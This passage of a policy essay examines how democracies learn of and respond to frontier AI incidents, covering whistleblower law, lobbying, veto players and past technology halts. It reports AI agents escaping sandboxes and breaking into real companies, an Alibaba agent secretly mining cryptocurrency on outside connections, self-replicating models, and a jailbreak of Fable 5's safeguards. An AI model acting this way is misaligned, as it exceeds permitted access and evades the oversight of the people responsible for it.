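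Reporters and legislators did more to expose what officials and companies did afterward. ABC News in Australia obtained the email that OpenAI had sent to the public inbox. Then Senator Fatima Payman requested the government's correspondence, and on November 23 a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of it. The messages show that staff in the minister's office had worried about OpenAI speaking publicly before the government was ready. A senior cybersecurity official planned to ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed.

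A democratic government wanted, like any other, to control when bad news came out. But an opposition or independent member of parliament could obtain evidence of this within about two months. By contrast, the Soviet state was still hiding the 1975 accident near Leningrad when Chernobyl exploded in 1986.

### Employees

No employee has publicly claimed to have exposed any of the four incidents, although the Journal's source may have been an employee. Employees have mostly warned about where the industry is heading, and for years the companies made it financially risky to do even that.

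In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned and would not sign, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and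 to accept public disclosure when those routes failed.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 shows how far employees can now go in publicly criticizing AI companies. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up the shares made him more credible, but it also suggests that colleagues with more to lose might stay quiet.

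He warned about incentives, telling Mills (2026) in a *Scoop* interview that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, so a regulator could not have opened a case on what he revealed.

The reaction inside the company was perhaps more informative. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes a public reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Such a public statement from a senior employee helps a government decide how much to trust the industry, but officials could not use it to identify which training run to stop.

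### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives employees of AI companies the most specific whistleblower protection in the United States. In August 2026, the EU extended its general whistleblower law to cover violations of the AI Act. In 2025, a bipartisan group in Congress proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would cover more people than the Californian law.

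| Law | Who has protection | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and others with a work connection | Violations of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public under certain conditions |
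| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that might let foreigners acquire the technology | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress, or people in the company who can investigate |

SB 53 forbids companies to punish covered employees for these disclosures or to make them sign contracts that prevent such disclosures. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who has seen only part of the evidence may not know whether a danger is that large.

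The definition of a covered employee leaves out many of the people most likely to see a problem. Coxon trained models and was probably not responsible for managing safety incidents. Irregular's staff ran the tests in which Claude and Gemini reached real companies, but they did not work for the developers. An older Californian law protects any employee who reports conduct to the authorities, but only if the conduct is illegal.

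The EU law covers contractors, but it protects reports of violations, and a danger may not violate any rule. The Right to Warn letter criticized the same weakness in whistleblower protections. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so someone who reported an escape during an internal test might find that the company had broken no rule.

Going to the press is the riskiest course under American law. Neither SB 53 nor the federal proposal protects a person who takes a concern straight to a reporter, so neither would have covered a source for the Journal's story about Google. This seems a serious omission, since a newspaper brought the Google case to light. The EU does protect public disclosure when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

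### What outsiders can learn about Chinese laboratories

No leading Chinese AI company is known to have published an account of a real-world breach comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. About half of them publish safety results, but these describe planned tests, not accidents.

One partial exception is a technical paper that a team at Alibaba published at the end of 2025 about an AI agent called ROME. The paper says the company's firewall flagged strange traffic from the training servers, which the researchers traced to the agent. It had opened a connection to an outside machine and used some of the computing power to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to. The team reported this in a few paragraphs of a long paper, and nothing suggests that anyone made them disclose it.

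Chinese researchers can also publish alarming findings about AI in general, even when these involve a Chinese product. In December 2024, scientists at Fudan University reported that models from Meta and Alibaba could copy themselves without human help, and that Alibaba's succeeded more often. Wang Lihong of China's internet regulator also warned in September 2026 about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack outside systems, according to Reuters. However, when the minister of state security wrote about specific models that threatened China's infrastructure, he named only American ones.

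Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours. That is far shorter than the 84 days Australia waited, and if companies obey, the Chinese government may learn about some accidents sooner than the US government does. It is unclear whether the rules would cover an agent that broke into somebody else's network, and companies still have the usual incentives to play incidents down.

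Chinese law limits what the public and foreign experts can learn about new software flaws. A 2021 regulation restricts the publication of flaws before a fix exists, and forbids people to give unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used on servers worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. Software maintainers generally consider this responsible, but China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry promptly. A Chinese engineer who discovers that an AI agent has escaped through an unknown flaw would have to consider the risk of a similar penalty before warning anyone abroad.

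Open-weight models partly compensate for this silence. The UK's AI Security Institute did not need an invitation from Moonshot to run the test in which Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, but it could not keep the result private. In this respect, a foreign scientist can study a leading Chinese model more freely than a closed American one. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyze the July attack after American models with tighter restrictions proved less useful.

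But testing the weights shows only what a model can do. The weights contain no record of an escape during training, an ignored alert, or a more capable version that the company has kept for itself. The British evaluators could have run Kimi K3 for a year without learning whether it had hacked a hospital from Moonshot's servers.

We therefore cannot tell much from the small number of known Chinese incidents. Suppose one country has 20 incidents and publishes half of them, while another has 60 and publishes one in twenty. The public would hear about ten in the safer country and three in the more dangerous one. China may have fewer incidents, since its companies have less computing power for long agent runs, but the public record would look much the same if those companies had more incidents and didn't publish them.

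The American record shows that catching AI dangers depends heavily on whether anyone looks for them. Before July 23, Anthropic did not know about its three breaches, and neither did the two victims it later contacted. The number of known breaches rose because the company read its old transcripts.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. One investor asked, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, whether the text defines an "incident". With a shared definition, both governments would at least be counting the same kinds of events.

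### What a classified AI project would change

A democracy could lose most of these channels by moving frontier AI into a secret government program. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Secrecy would make it harder for China or anyone else to steal the most dangerous models.

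If agents from such a project had attacked Hugging Face, the company could still have detected them and published its notice. It would probably never have learned whose agents they were, because that information came from OpenAI. There would have been no admission to prompt Anthropic's own search. METR's researchers would have needed security clearances and could not have published freely. A reporter's source could have faced prosecution under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Intelligence employees can take classified concerns to an inspector general or to certain committees of Congress, but not to the public. The EU's whistleblower law also does not override rules on classified information.

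The original Manhattan Project suggests how long such secrets can last. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to study its effects, in nearly every case without informed consent. The public learned five of their names only in 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome identified them in *The Albuquerque Tribune*.

Warnings also failed to reach leaders. Seventy scientists in Chicago signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard in July 1945, asking President Harry Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan before offering it terms and a chance to surrender. They sent it through official channels, and Truman apparently never saw it. They lived in a democracy, but the bomb project's secrecy left them as dependent on their superiors as the engineers who knew about the Chernobyl reactor's flaws.

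A secret project could have some safety advantages. Government inspectors with clearances and legal powers might see far more than METR could in six days, and public employees would not lose valuable shares by raising an alarm. But the inspectors might answer to the same officials who wanted the project to succeed, which is the weakness of China's AI regulators. Congress would be the main outside check, and its record from the 1940s is discouraging. In 1943, investigators for Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime waste began asking about a huge plant in Washington State that was going to make plutonium. The secretary of war told Truman that the plant was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to drop the inquiry.

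## Why do democracies act late or weakly on catastrophic risks?

By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law setting safety requirements for frontier AI, even though Americans had read about AI agents breaking into companies and a researcher resigning from Anthropic in alarm. Political scientists usually explain such inaction in one of three ways: voters may not reward prevention, the industry may win over the officials who oversee it, or too many people may be able to block a new law. The third explanation is the easiest to see in the American record on AI, while the evidence for the other two is more mixed.

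### Do voters reward prevention?

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They followed each county over time so that lasting differences between counties would not distort the results. When relief spending after a disaster rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in that county. On average, the party gained one vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and hurricane planning, did not measurably increase its vote.

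Preparedness spending nevertheless saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra $6.7 million spent over two presidential terms prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next term, or $7.37 for every dollar. They expected the savings to continue, but reduced them by about a third with each successive term to account for interest and wear. The total was about $15 for every dollar spent. This is an average for projects that the government chose to fund, and the best project it turned down would probably have saved less.

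Despite the paper's title, its own tests suggest that short-sightedness is probably not the reason. If voters cared only about the recent past, spending in the final year before an election should have counted for more, but it didn't. Voters responded instead to who received the money, rewarding payments that went directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief spending on shared needs such as clearing debris. This is worse for AI safety than short-sightedness would be, because even a law that prevented a disaster within months would not pay voters directly.

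Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do value prevention. In two large national surveys, most respondents preferred prevention to relief, supported more spending on it even at the expense of other programs, and favored hypothetical candidates who pursued it. Respondents can choose a hypothetical candidate without giving anything up, so the researchers also looked at real ballot measures on disaster prevention, which passed about as often as other measures. The researchers suspect that voters fail to reward prevention because they rarely hear about it. A new flood wall may get no coverage, whereas relief follows a disaster already in the news.

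Polls on AI support their view. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, while only 12% of Americans wanted less. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. A year earlier, 80% had told Gallup that the government should maintain AI safety rules even if they slowed development, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025).

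Politicians have reasons to discount these large majorities. Navigator Research found that AI still ranked below inflation and the economy. Respondents to the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China, so a president could claim public support for either course. Support for more regulation also grew by six points between December 2025 and October 2026, a period that included the summer's break-ins. Some of these voters may have been reacting to harm that had already happened, as Healy and Malhotra would expect.

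Three state legislators who had each written a major state law on AI ran for Congress in 2026. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado won, while Alex Bores of New York lost his primary. Writing preventive legislation evidently did not ruin their chances, but three cases are too few to show that it helped, especially since each candidate had plenty of outside money behind him.

### How Japan's nuclear regulator came to serve its industry

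Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. It need not involve bribery. The Fukushima nuclear accident is a well-documented example from a democracy. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down. Japan's parliament appointed its first independent commission of inquiry. In his introduction to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published in July 2012, chairman Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster".

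The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. Its officials knew less about reactors than the companies did and relied on the companies' expertise. Both sides had reasons to avoid new safety rules. The companies feared that stricter rules would force them to shut down reactors and would strengthen residents' lawsuits against them. The officials had assured the public that the plants were already safe, so a new requirement would have looked like an admission that they had been wrong.

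Over time, the companies came to shape the rules. In the early 1990s, a second government body considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of electrical power, and asked the operators to draft reasons why this was unnecessary. By 2006, both the safety agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, knew that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its power, but the agency did not order TEPCO to fix this. In 2008, TEPCO's own staff calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 meters, well above the ground on which the reactors stood. TEPCO did not tell the agency about that figure until four days before the 2011 tsunami.

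Warnings are easy to find after a disaster, and a commission might exaggerate how clear they were. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares this inquiry with three others, whose organizers each expected the rest to be biased. But the four inquiries mostly agreed that regulatory oversight had been weak, although TEPCO's own report differed on some points.

Regulatory capture happens in autocracies too. The Soviet officials responsible for Chernobyl's reactor design were slow to correct a known flaw, and China's AI regulators answer to leaders who want the industry to grow. Japan's parliament, however, could publicly expose the capture of its government's nuclear regulator. Japan replaced the agency with one outside the industry ministry in September 2012, after the Fukushima accident had led more than 100,000 people to leave their homes.

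The United States has no regulator with general authority over frontier AI, so there is little for the industry to capture. But officials and outside evaluators depend on the companies for access to the models, and similar dependence was one of the conditions that led to capture in Japan. For now, the industry mainly influences the politicians who decide whether to write binding rules.

### Lobbyists and campaign money

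AI companies lobby much more than they used to. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta reported more than $24 million in 2024, though that covered all its lobbying, not just AI. In Europe, *Time* magazine obtained a 2022 document in which OpenAI argued to EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. The final text of the AI Act did not class general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI got what it wanted, but other companies and some governments wanted the same thing, so OpenAI's own influence is an inference.

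In the United States, money for election campaigns is probably more important than lobbying budgets. The industry's main tool is the super PAC, a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* used federal records to trace the donors of two rival networks. Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares what the two sides spent and how their candidates fared:

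| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Amount spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is not good evidence of influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarized in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Two industry-linked committees spent a combined $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Donald Trump had carried the state by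 18 points two years earlier (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost, as the industry wanted. But his supporters at Public First spent almost twice as much as his opponents, so money alone cannot explain his defeat. The industry's attack seemed to help him at first. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described it as a boost for a candidate who had been far from the front of the field.

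Both networks pulled back as the election approached. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarizes an Intercept analysis that found the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Greg Brockman also backed out of a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected.

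Campaign records show who paid and which candidates benefited, but not whether the money changed a legislator's vote. Some of the winners clearly did not feel bound by it. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who went on to support state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Others may have avoided the subject altogether. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the industry, argues that the aim was to intimidate lawmakers out of taking political risks. This is plausible, but voting records would not show whether a legislator quietly dropped a bill after watching the campaign against Bores.

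Blocking a law also takes much less influence than passing one. An industry that wants to keep the current rules needs allies at only one of the points where a bill can fail, as NDTV Profit points out, while supporters of regulation have to win at all of them.

Anthropic's role raises the opposite suspicion, that a large company may want regulation because it hurts smaller rivals. The economist George Stigler made this a standard argument in 1971, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of it in 2025. California's law counts against the simplest version of the charge, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which covers Anthropic but not small startups.

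### Why it is so hard to change the law

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) gives the standard account of gridlock. A policy can change only if every veto player prefers the new version to the existing one. Adding veto players, or widening the differences between their preferences, usually reduces the number of changes they would all accept.

Suppose we rate AI regulation from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict) and the current law is at 2. The House wants 8, the senator whose vote decides whether a bill can proceed wants 5, and the president wants 3. Each will accept a new law if it is closer to their ideal than the current one. The House would accept anything above 2, the senator anything between 2 and 8, and the president anything between 2 and 4, so only a law between 2 and 4 can pass. If voters elected a new House that wanted 10, the range would still be 2 to 4, because the president would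 still reject anything above 4.

Gridlock is more dangerous in AI policy than in most other areas because AI keeps changing while legislators are deadlocked. A rule that was adequate for a chatbot may be useless for an agent that can break into a hospital's computers, even if nobody has voted to weaken the rule.

Real American bills face at least as many obstacles. Most need 60 of the 100 senators, plus a House majority and the president's signature. Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) explains that overriding a veto requires 67 senators and 290 House members. Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026, but with 54 senators they would still need six Republicans to pass most bills and 13 to override a veto.

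### California's veto and the laws that followed

California came closest to a strict American law in 2024, when its legislature passed Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than $100 million and 10²⁶ operations to train, and China's export proposal later used the same operations threshold. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Anthropic thought the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

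Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and so might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. Some independent critics shared this objection, so we cannot conclude that he acted for the companies. But the veto does show that a single veto player can block a bill the legislature passed by wide margins. The legislature had not overridden a governor's veto in more than four decades, and it did not override this one.

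Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require outside audits or a way to shut a model down. New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The legislature's version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to bring it much closer to California's law, with a maximum fine of $3 million. Illinois has since added its own law, SB 315.

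Supporters of regulation in California and New York got laws passed only by giving up the provisions that could have stopped a dangerous model. They also lost time. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, more than two years after Governor Newsom vetoed California's stronger bill.

### The attempt to override the states

The Trump administration and much of the industry want one federal framework instead of differing state laws. Their argument is reasonable, because fifty sets of rules could be expensive to follow without making anyone safer. But the early proposals would have blocked state rules without replacing them with comparable federal ones.

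In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depended on what judges would accept. The administration was still pressing for a single framework in April 2026, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, but Congress had not passed one by late November.

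The best reply to the complaint about gridlock is that Congress's many veto points stopped a strict federal law but also kept Congress from overriding state laws. Federalism let California act when the federal government would not. In a more centralized democracy, a national government that opposed AI regulation could have blocked it nationwide.

California is also an unusually useful place to pass AI laws, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. But a state cannot control chip exports or sign a treaty with China, and it risks losing investment if its rules are much stricter than its neighbors'. State laws are therefore better suited to making companies disclose dangers than to slowing the whole industry.

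### The White House Accord and the EU's delay

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump could agree to it in weeks because it required no vote in Congress. For the same reason, it is voluntary and the government cannot legally enforce it. A company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment at most, unless it had also misled customers or investors in breach of an existing law.

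The European Union has a binding AI law but has postponed part of it. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit and policing, were due to apply from August 2026. Companies complained, correctly, that the technical standards they needed were not ready, and executives from more than 40 European businesses asked for a two-year pause. The EU moved the deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review. The change took about eight months from the European Commission's proposal in November 2025, while the original Act took more than three years. The approaching deadline surely helped, but veto players also seem to find it easier to agree to postpone a burden than to impose one.

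The EU did not postpone the part of the Act that matters more for catastrophic risk. That part requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test these models itself, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. No American state has powers this strong, though the Commission would have to be willing to use them against large American companies over their government's objections.

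| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Main duties | Could officials stop a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed | Outside audits, ability to shut a model down, no release at unreasonable risk | Yes, through the courts |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish safety plans, report incidents | No, fines only |
| New York's RAISE Act | In effect from January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | No, fines only |
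| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes, within the EU |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | No |

### What the new Congress can change

Elections allow voters to remove the people who block a policy, and the 2026 midterms removed many of them. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress, and the vote was at least partly about AI. In exit polls, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The second question combined fear of the technology with anger about local construction and electricity bills, so it probably overstates how many people voted on catastrophic risk. The day after the election, the Senate Democrats' leader, Chuck Schumer, listed the cost of living, corruption and restraining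 Trump as priorities, but not AI (Murray and Miranda, *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*).

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes Democrats' plans for AI. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue a developer when its AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. Most Democratic proposals would set minimum federal rules and let states go further, so Congress is now much less likely to override state AI laws.

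Few of these proposals are likely to become law soon. The administration has opposed binding safety mandates, and Trump remains president until January 2029. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes his promise to become "Mr. Veto", although he added that he would probably make deals at some point. Democrats are also divided over whether AI companies should need a license or a federal charter like a bank's. The bills with the best chances either already have support in both parties, as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act do, or could become part of a defense or spending bill that Trump would find hard to reject.

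But the new majority can investigate without his signature. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and subpoena company records, including records of the weeks that OpenAI did not let METR and Redwood examine. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. By comparison, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The companies can decline a request, and they could fight a subpoena in court for months.

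## Have democracies ever stopped or slowed a risky technology?

Democracies have halted risky technologies several times, occasionally within hours. They have mostly done so without first passing a new law, which avoids the veto players that slow down Congress. As with China's halts, the important details are who gave the order, how completely people obeyed it and how long the halt lasted.

### Recombinant DNA

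In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected that the bacteria might escape, and he dropped the plan. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

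Scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments for seven months without a government order, and nobody is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into rules for the research it funded. Congress considered extending the rules to private companies but never passed a bill.

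In July 1976 the elected city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a stricter halt. It stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, most of them not scientists, to study the question. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977.

The scientists' pause had advantages that a pause on AI would lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and very little commercial money was at stake. A biologist who ignored the letter would also have depended on these colleagues to review his papers and grant applications.

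### Gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. Several accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, had raised doubts about whether scientists could contain such viruses. The order stopped about 20 projects, but the government later exempted roughly half. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a new review process for such proposals.

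The White House could act alone because it was withholding federal money. But it could only ask privately funded laboratories to join the pause, and it had no control over foreign laboratories that did not need American grants. The dispute continued, and President Trump ordered a new suspension in May 2025. Withholding federal money would have little effect on frontier AI, because private investors pay for most of it.

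### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's halt to nuclear power took the longest and was the most complete. In 2002, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase it out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 it shut the oldest ones within days. Huge protests followed, and two weeks after the accident the Greens won control of Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had governed for 58 years. That June, parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off gas supplies.

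China froze approvals of new reactors for 19 months after the Fukushima accident, then went back to building them. Germany kept to its phase-out largely because its anti-nuclear movement dated from the 1970s and had a political party to represent it, so a chancellor who reopened the question would have lost votes. The plants' owners sued, and judges ruled one of the 2011 shutdown orders unlawful because the authorities had not given the company a hearing. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the owners about €2.4 billion, but it still planned to close the reactors.

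The nuclear exit probably did not make Germans safer. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that pollution from the coal plants that replaced the reactors killed about 1,100 people a year. Public opposition can sustain a halt for decades, but the public may be opposing the wrong technology.

### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users the same day. The authority, which is independent of the government, relied on existing European privacy law. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way to opt out, and ChatGPT returned after four weeks.

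Many Italians evidently got around the block. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as more people used tools that disguise their location. The order also had no effect on how OpenAI trained its next model in the United States.

### Washington's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

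On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Both shared one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense.

The Commerce Department's letter barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off access for everyone within hours.

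The US Commerce Department restricted access to an AI model using export-control law, which normally governs what companies may send abroad. An "is informed" letter lets the department tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a license. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He found the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export.

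Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. Anthropic had arguably exported nothing, because a user who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or code. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country.

The reason was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including much weaker ones.

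Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But the government's motive is also in doubt, because it reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in a separate legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order.

The Commerce Department let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and had promised the government earlier access to future models. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

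The suspension resembles China's treatment of Ant Group. In both cases, officials suddenly stopped one prominent company after a dispute and released it once it agreed to closer supervision. But Anthropic publicly disputed the order the same evening, Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and a company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Negotiation ended the suspension before any court did, so nobody knows whether the order was legal.

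The order showed that an American administration can remove a frontier model from the market in one evening, without Congress or published criteria. It did not stop Anthropic from training models, and it probably prevented little harm if weaker models could do the same things. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes what followed the order as a "secret, de facto licensing system", under which OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models were exempt.

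### The Texas grid pause

American states can slow AI by limiting its electricity supply. In 2026 Texas paused approvals for data centers seeking to connect to its power grid. Such a pause delays new computing capacity but leaves existing data centers running, and companies can respond by building in another state or generating their own power. It is also a crude way to reduce catastrophic risk, because a grid operator needs to know how much power a data center will use but not what its computers will do.

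### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

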